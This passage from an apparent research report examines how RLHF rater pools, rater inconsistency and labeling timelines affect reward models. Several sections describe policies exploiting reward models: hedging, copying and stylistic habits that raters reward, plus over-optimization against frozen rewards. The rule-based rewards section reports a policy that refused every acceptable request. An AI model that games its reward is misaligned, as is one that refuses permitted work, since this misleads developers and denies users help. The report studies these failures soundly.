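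A developer could fix this by sending some of each rater's conversations to other people, but hiring another 50 raters who never mention gardening would not help.

### Models that learn who wrote the question

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for a similar problem in OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MNLI, three datasets used to train and test language models. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, they wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. In each dataset, a few people wrote a large part of the data.

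The researchers trained BERT and tested it on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data, five annotators at a time. They compared its accuracy on these examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. The effective numbers below come from the reported shares of the five most productive annotators, on the generous assumption that everyone else contributed equally.

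| Dataset | Annotators | Written by the top five | Effective number, at most | Change in accuracy on unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% | 10 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% | 12 | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 22% | 67 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five sets of unseen annotators. The model had evidently learned something about how particular people write questions, which didn't help with questions written by others. The effect was weakest in MNLI, which has by far the least concentrated pool. MNLI also has over 70 times as many examples as OpenBookQA, so concentration may not fully explain the weaker effect.

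Geva and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that models did worse on some annotators' questions simply because those questions were harder. For each of the top five annotators, they removed that person's examples from the training data, then put back up to 30% of them while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the person's other questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI. If the questions in the first two datasets had been difficult in themselves, a few samples from their author should not have helped so much.

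The model could also identify authors. For the five most productive, its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and below 0.5 on MNLI.

These drops are probably far larger than any in a reward model, because a rater who only picks the better of two answers reveals much less about herself than someone who writes a question. InstructGPT's drop was 2.8 points. But Anthropic's raters also wrote the messages that came before their choices, so a reward model could in principle learn to recognise a prolific rater's writing style and favour the answers she would prefer whenever a user writes like her. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers, so their style gave no clue to the rater's tastes.

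Geva and colleagues recommended that a test set always have different annotators from the training set. This advice is easy to follow in RLHF, since a developer only has to record who gave each label and set aside a few people's labels for testing.

### A pool from 75 countries

Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers were all based in the US. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much wider pool of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They chose what to discuss with 21 language models, though the researchers steered two thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

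The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. In the US sample, where participants usually saw four replies to their opening message, even the most popular model wrote the favorite only 45% of the time.

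However, chance explains some of these differences. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the ten best models varied a lot from draw to draw. A developer who replaces 100 raters and gets a different ranking should therefore not assume that the new raters have different standards.

The researchers also simulated groups of participants choosing one model for everybody. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose a model that the whole population liked less than the one chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose models that the population rated higher on average than the choices of representative groups, but these models left non-white participants worse off. Changing the rater pool can therefore raise average approval while giving some users a worse assistant.

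Most of the PRISM evidence concerns values, on which the researchers expected people to disagree. Participants largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a wide spread. PRISM is good evidence that the choice of raters matters for a question about abortion. It is much weaker evidence about false confidence, because raters in different countries are about equally unlikely to know an obscure fact such as when the Vasa sank.

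### Generous raters and strict ones

PRISM records who gave each score, so researchers can also ask how individuals differ. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, took a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fitted a small correction for each person:

predicted score = α × reward + β

Here β is the person's baseline and α is how much their scores change when the reward changes by one. Because an estimate from a handful of ratings is unreliable, Raj pulled each person's values towards the population average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings. For 1,394 participants, this reduced the typical error in predicting their unseen scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%.

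Nearly all of this reduction came from correcting the baseline, β, which captures how some raters give higher marks than others. Correcting β alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and correcting α alone reduced it by 0.7%. If one rater gives two replies 80 and 70, and another gives them 40 and 30, they differ by 40 points on each reply but agree about which is better and by how much. Asking them to compare the two replies removes this difference without any calibration.

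The reward model correctly predicted which reply people would prefer 68.3% of the time with or without Raj's correction, because multiplying two scores by the same positive number and adding the same constant to both never changes their order.

Calibration might still help methods in which the size of a score matters. In one small reinforcement learning test, Raj found that the uncorrected reward collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. This is a single result in a workshop paper, and someone should repeat it before developers rely on it.

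Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted how a person used the scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in baselines. A pool balanced on all six traits would therefore still contain generous and strict raters. This doesn't contradict the regional differences that Kirk and colleagues found, which concern which models people like rather than how high they score them.

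### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some variation in a pool comes from individual raters changing their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filter for inconsistent raters reversed many judgments of harm, first measured how often this happens in PRISM. They looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Across all pairs the figure was only 20%, so raters with many pairs were presumably more consistent than the rest.

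One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. These scores are hard to explain by a stable preference.

They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. Three pairs is a small sample, and raters may see differences in wording that the researchers missed, but a 100-point difference is hard to explain that way.

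Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the variation, though small effects remain possible. So a developer can't find consistent raters with a questionnaire. It would have to test them by hiding repeated items in their work, which is easy to do.

It is less clear that a developer should remove inconsistent raters. Consistent raters in PluriHarms also gave higher harm scores, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The scale may explain at least part of this pattern, because a person who gives almost every request 90 or more out of 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency would then partly select people who rate almost everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering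 would improve a reward model.

Rater inconsistency also limits what InstructGPT's test can show. If a rater's choice depends on her mood, no reward model can predict it, even one trained on her labels. Such inconsistency lowers accuracy both on the raters who supplied the training labels (72.4%) and on held-out raters (69.6%), and contributes little to the gap between them. The test can therefore show that raters share most of the predictable part of their choices, but not that this part is large.

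### Answers that are too much alike

A change of pool will seem to have no effect if the old and new raters only see answers they have no reason to rate differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, religious and secular raters may well choose the same one.

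Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose between replies selected to express different values, such as tradition or self-expression. Preferences varied a great deal within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Almost all of the models' English replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the people had preferences within the models' range.

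On average, four replies sampled as usual included one with traditional values for only 15% of prompts. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on preferences for particular values, using replies collected each way. Models trained on the ordinary replies did hardly better than chance at expressing the preferred values, while those trained on the varied replies won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original models. A judge based on GPT-4o supplied the preferences and scored the results, so this shows what models can learn from a set of replies, not how human raters would have labeled them.

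Raters can't reveal different values when both answers they compare express the same ones, so any comparison of rater pools can miss real differences. A developer could replace 20 Americans with a thousand people from five countries, find that the reward model hardly changes, and wrongly conclude that the two groups want the same thing. InstructGPT's figure of seven eighths may be too high for the same reason.

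A single reward model for the whole pool can lose the differences between raters' answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues with simulated raters. A model trained on one rater who liked both short and long answers, but not medium-length ones, behaved very differently from a model trained on two raters, one who liked short answers and one who liked long ones. An extreme case shows why. If one rater always prefers the shorter answer and the other always prefers the longer, their pooled labels show no preference about length.

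Dumoulin and colleagues addressed the problem by using a separate model for each rater. This worked in artificial settings, but nobody had shown that it worked on larger problems.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, made such questions easier to study. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and records who made each one. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, whereas Anthropic's data and PRISM have one person per prompt. Researchers need this overlap to separate group error from idiosyncratic error.

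### Broad pools and style

PRISM's broad and varied rater pool still favored certain styles, which suggests that style exploits don't come only from the habits of a few paid raters. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort the ratings, but participants still gave higher scores to replies with more characters. They also liked numbered points and replies that ended in a question, such as an offer to say more. They disliked line breaks and strongly disliked refusals.

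Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. That may understate their influence, because the total variation includes differences between generous and strict raters that are unrelated to the replies. Even 6% is enough to matter once a policy trains on these scores. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with 100 outputs, the highest-scoring one would be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in the features that participants liked. Not all of this is an exploit, because with a limit of 50 words a longer reply may well be more useful, and a refusal often deserves a low score.

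Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare replies from two models, have a broad pool of raters that rotates constantly, but the pool isn't necessarily representative. Kirk and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's users as a narrow community particularly interested in coding and similar tasks. When they ranked models on the site's data with the same method as for PRISM, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better than in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did worse. They couldn't say whether the people, the topics or the incentives caused the difference.

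The site's votes also trained the general reward model in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, but the bugs in that setup make the result weak evidence on whether a huge, changing rater pool protects against persuasive falsehoods.

None of these people, whether PRISM's participants or visitors to a voting site, had guidelines or training. Their preference for longer replies therefore shows how people rate when nobody has told them to discount length. A broad pool given a rule like the one OpenAI gave its raters of book summaries might do much better than either the pool or the rule alone.

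### Fixed and rotated pools

None of these studies trained one policy under a fixed rater pool and another under a rotated one. Anthropic's pool changed during its project, and Bai, Jones and colleagues thought worker quality had probably improved. But the policies were changing too, and the researchers mention the new workers only as a complication in judging their results.

A simple experiment could compare keeping the same raters with replacing them. Suppose a developer trains two policies over four rounds of labeling. The same 20 people label every round for one policy, while 20 new people label each round for the other. The guidelines, rater training and number of labels are the same for both. Each policy trains on its own pool's labels, and the developer either keeps old labels for both policies or discards them for both. At the end, raters from neither pool compare the two policies,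 and people with sources and plenty of time check what each policy says.

If the theory is right, the new raters should find fewer odd habits in the policy from the rotated pool, particularly if the developer kept all the labels. The checkers should find about as many confident falsehoods in both policies. A large difference in falsehoods would suggest that newcomers notice things that experienced raters have stopped seeing.

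A researcher could run a cheaper version on Community Alignment, where annotators are already identified. She could divide them into separate groups, train a reward model on each group's labels, and compare a policy trained against only one group's model with a policy whose training switches between the groups' models. Nobody would judge the new policies' outputs during training, so the experiment would not capture how raters get used to a policy's style. But it would show how much a policy's behavior depends on who labeled the data.

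## How long a revision takes and how fast a policy adapts

Even a good change to the guidelines or the rater pool has no effect on a policy until the developer has collected new labels and trained on them. If that takes two months and a policy can learn to exploit the old labels in a day, whether the developer can keep up depends on what happens to the policy while the raters are working.

### The time each step takes

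Developers rarely publish a timetable, so parts of the revision loop have no documented duration at all.

| Step | Reported time or effort | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | For drops in label quality, often after the training run had ended | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Rewriting the guidelines | No published figure found | |
| Training the raters | No published figure found | |
| Labeling | 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks | Bai and colleagues |
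| Labeling | Thousands of hours for about 65,000 comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Retraining | New reward models and policies roughly every week | Bai and colleagues |
| Retraining | About 320 GPU-days for the larger policy | Stiennon and colleagues |

The time it takes to detect a problem probably varies the most. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, but that fault was obvious in ordinary use. A less obvious fault, such as a wrong date for the Vasa, could go unnoticed for years.

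Rewriting a guideline may take an hour, but finding out whether raters understand it takes longer. When Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries scored separately for accuracy, coverage and coherence, they had a few raters try the new instructions before bringing in a larger group.

Some of the experiments described earlier taught people a rule in a single session. But the annotators in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* had spent several months labeling similar prompts under similar instructions. A developer who replaces such a team loses that experience, so changing the pool is probably slower than changing a rule.

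If the labels for the 2020 summaries took 3,000 hours, forty raters working 25 hours a week would need about three weeks to produce them. The 320 GPU-days of retraining would take about five days on 64 GPUs, and less with more. A developer can also hire more raters to speed up labeling, but each one needs training before her labels are usable.

### A weekly loop at Anthropic

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran a fast, well-documented loop with human raters. They trained the best policy they could, let raters chat with it and compare its replies, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. Then they trained new reward models and policies, repeating the process roughly weekly for about five weeks. To keep the replies varied, they gave raters several versions of the policy at once.

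The researchers wanted to improve the reward model where it was weakest. Its training data contained few very good replies, so its scores became less reliable as the policy improved. To check that fresh labels helped, they trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on the same number, drawn equally from the early data, a middle stage and the weekly rounds. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. The settings and the amount of data were the same, so the newer comparisons must account for the preference.

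This is good evidence for refreshing labels, but the method required only new comparisons, not new instructions. The raters already knew the task, and the researchers let them judge helpfulness largely by their own intuitions. A developer who also had to write, test and teach a rule could hardly have done it all in a week.

The weekly rounds also included no harmlessness comparisons, so they provided no new judgments of the evasive replies that the old instructions about harm had encouraged.

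Anthropic's figures show another delay, which would affect any developer who changed the guidelines but kept the old labels. Before the weekly rounds, the project had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. The rounds added about 4,400 a week. Suppose a new guideline had changed raters' minds completely about some feature, so that they chose it 30% of the time instead of 70%. After five weeks, the pooled labels would still favor the feature 63% of the time. The new labels would not outnumber the old ones until the 22nd week. (This assumes that the feature appears equally often in old and new pairs and that every label has the same weight.)

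If the feature appears in one in twenty of the 96,000 old pairs, the developer could correct the mistake by having raters judge just those 4,800 pairs again, without wasting the other labels. This would take slightly more than a week at Anthropic's pace. The pairs are easy to find if the feature is something like a bulleted list, but much harder to find if it is a confident falsehood.

### Why OpenAI stopped labeling the live policy

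OpenAI had tried an even faster arrangement in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues sent the summarization policy's outputs to raters throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times during a single run. They kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for raters at any time. The number of labels they required before the policy produced its nth output was

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels collected before training began and N is the total. This schedule asks for most of the labels early, when the policy is changing from a model that raters have already seen into one that they haven't. By the halfway point, raters had to have supplied three quarters of the labels still outstanding at the start.

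Labeling the live policy's outputs seemed to help with summaries. Raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on judgments of the original model's outputs for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The researchers warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human raters is expensive. Live labeling made no noticeable difference on two simpler tasks, writing cheerful or vividly descriptive text.

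The drawback was that labeling, reward modeling and policy training all had to work at the same time, so a bug in any of them stopped the whole run. Scale, the labeling company, worked hard to adapt its quality checks, but keeping the labels good for long remained difficult.

The researchers therefore recommended collecting labels in batches. A developer would collect a set of labels, train the reward model, freeze it while training the policy, and then collect labels on the new policy's outputs. Each batch could take much longer to arrive, which would leave time to check the labels before training on them. Stiennon and colleagues did this a year later, and Meta also collected labels for its Llama 2 chat models in batches.

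Labeling in batches also works better for revising guidelines, because the developer can rewrite the instructions and retrain the raters between batches. With live labeling, if the developer introduced a rule halfway through a run, the reward model's data would mix judgments made under the old and new guidelines, and the policy would already have trained on the older judgments.

### How far a policy can train on one reward

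Freezing a reward model gives the policy more time to exploit the reward model's faults. The standard example is a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, in which raters' approval of summaries rose under light training and fell under heavy training. The researchers trained several policies with different KL penalties and compared how far each had moved from the starting model, rather than tracking one policy over time.

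They measured the distance in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Their final policies had moved 14 and 18 nats, while the most heavily trained policy from which they published samples had moved about 250. A distance of 14 nats means that the policy's own summaries had become about 1.2 million times as likely as before, averaged on a logarithmic scale. That factor is for a whole summary, and spread over 48 tokens it is about 1.3 per token.

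Because the curve reflects reward-model error, it can't show how soon a policy learns an exploit that raters like. Their approval would keep rising, so a developer couldn't detect the exploit by waiting for approval to fall.

Other experiments suggest how early reward-model error begins to matter. In Anthropic's test with two reward models, the scores diverged after about 150,000 samples, less than a third of one pass through the roughly 506,000 prompts available for training. In more recent experiments by Wang and colleagues, a forecast of which reward edits would help could stay accurate for 30 steps and fail by step 200. Steps, samples and nats measure different things, so these results don't give a single safe limit.

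Exploits can also grow well before overall quality begins to fall. For example, if raters slightly overrate answers with numbered lists, lists may become more common from the start of training while the answers are still improving in other ways.

### Fourteen hours against seven days

The contrast between human labeling and machine training looks alarming in hours. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, the amount of computing that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do in 60 days. On machines sustaining 100 petaflop/s, an assumed speed, this would take

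60 / 100 = 0.6 days, or about 14 hours

A weekly refresh takes 168 hours. In principle, the developer could complete almost 12 such runs before the next labels arrived.

The policy changes only when the developer trains it, so the developer can finish a run, or stop it early, and wait for the revision. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues built a system that paused training whenever raters fell behind schedule and resumed once they caught up. Faster machines would have made the pauses longer without giving the policy more training against the old reward.

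Clock time matters more once people are using the model. If a developer releases an assistant that invents sources, it will keep inventing them until a corrected version is ready, even though training has stopped. A developer under pressure to release may also decide not to wait for the revision.

A better measure of the risk during training is how much the policy is optimized against each version of the reward. In the 2019 runs, the policy produced two million outputs over 20 versions, an average of 100,000 per version. Early versions were used for far fewer outputs than late ones. If the researchers divided the remaining labels into 20 equal parts, the policy produced about 50,000 outputs under the first version and about 450,000 under the last. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained each final policy for a million outputs against a single frozen version.

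By this measure, humans supervised the 2019 policy much more closely than the later ones, but it ended up copying almost everything. Retraining the reward model 19 times did not discourage copying, because raters with the same instructions kept approving of it. Faster feedback evidently can't correct an exploit that raters approve of. The later policies copied less despite having ten times as much training per version, although they also started from a model that rarely copied whole sentences.

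Stopping at a KL limit has a similar weakness. It restricts the policy's total movement, but a simple habit may need very little of that. Take the hedging example from InstructGPT, where a slight preference among raters could lift hedging from 1% of answers to about 60%. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99) = 2.1 nats

A policy with a limit of 14 nats could therefore learn to hedge in most of its answers and still have 12 nats left for everything else. A much lower limit would prevent this, but it would also reduce the gain in reward. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Stopping at a quarter of the divergence would give up about half of the gain, and the developer couldn't confine that loss to reward earned by exploiting raters.

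It still makes sense to pause training when a developer knows that the reward is wrong. If raters are about to relabel the pairs that contain invented quotations, more training on the old labels can only make the model more likely to invent them. But the developer has to find the problem first, and how long that step takes is the hardest to predict.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Waiting for new labels helps only if the next round can undo what the policy learned in the last one. Wolf and colleagues tested this in simulation by comparing different starting points for each new policy. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labeled answers to 1,000 prompts in every round. Much smaller reward models then learned from those labels, so the researchers could always compare the learned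 reward with the simulated rater's score.

In the first round, a policy that moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point ended up with a negative true score. By the fourth round, the main methods that restarted from the original supervised model kept their true scores above zero even at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every method tried.

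Policies did much worse when each round started from the last trained policy. They over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had become less varied, so a better reward model had fewer alternatives to encourage. Starting partway between the earlier starting point and the trained policy worked better, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong still didn't recover.

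Developers should keep the original supervised model and restart training from it after a revision. This takes more compute than continuing from the latest policy, but it avoids having to train away an exploit that the policy learned after the supervised stage. Restarting helps less if the exploit was already common in the original model.

The improvement over the four rounds provides little evidence about what happens when raters are mistaken. The researchers defined quality by the simulated rater's own standard, so that rater could never approve of the wrong thing. Human raters who trust confident falsehoods would presumably do so in all four rounds, and the learned reward would match their mistake more closely each round.

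Pooling the labels from every round worked best while the rater's standard stayed fixed, but a change of guidelines might easily reverse that result. A useful extension of the experiment would change the simulated rater's standard after the second round and measure how long the old preference lasted under each method.

### Adding a rule without new labels

A developer can sometimes avoid the slow work of relabeling data by adding the new rule to the reward directly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes a mistake by human annotators who ranked replies to users talking about self-harm. Some favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing the labels would have meant collecting new ones or reviewing the old ones, both of which are slow and expensive.

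The method, which OpenAI published in 2024, starts by breaking a policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities goes on top of the ordinary reward:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is the probability that the first statement is true and w₁ is its weight, which can be negative. To choose the weights, the researchers generated four replies, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, to each of about 6,700 prompts. They adjusted the weights until better replies scored higher than worse ones. The adjustment takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of request. For human judgments of safety, they used only 518 replies, which they had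 labeled themselves.

The team compared the resulting policy with one trained on human safety labels and one trained only to be helpful. Its researchers judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Acceptable requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
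| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is low if either is low. The policy trained with rules scored slightly higher than the one with no safety training and much higher than the one trained on human labels. F1 gives equal weight to avoiding unsafe content and answering ordinary requests, which may not be what a developer wants. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts, three automatic graders found unsafe content in 4% to 5% of the replies from the policy trained with rules, and in about 1% or less of those from the policy trained on human labels.

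The first human labels were also flawed. The first policy trained on them refused every acceptable request in the test set. The annotators had instructions to include a range of good and bad replies, but their data contained too few refusals that deserved a low score. The researchers discovered this only after the reinforcement learning run and had to repair the data. The annotators had detailed guidelines and months of experience, so even good instructions don't guarantee labels from which a reward model can learn the rule.

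A test using outdated safety data is more relevant to revision. It added the rules to a reward model trained on that data, which had led its policy to refuse too much. With the rules in place, the new policy was safer and refused acceptable requests 10% less often, and nobody had to relabel the old data. Adding rules is probably the quickest way to fix a fault that a developer can describe in a sentence.

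The method took more work than collecting 518 labels. The researchers also had to write the statements, adjust the grader's instructions by hand and generate thousands of examples. They needed a very capable grader, too. Their largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. The ordinary reward model was still trained on human comparisons of helpfulness.

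A policy may also need to train on more of the relevant prompts to learn a new rule. With the default mix of prompts, the policy did poorly on the style of its replies in conversations about self-harm, like the one in the hotline example. The researchers improved the style by training on more of those prompts.

As with human raters, a written rule works best for faults that are visible in the reply. A grader can detect that a reply gives a US telephone number to someone who has mentioned living in Leeds, but to penalize a wrong date for the Vasa, it would need to have learned the correct date or look it up.
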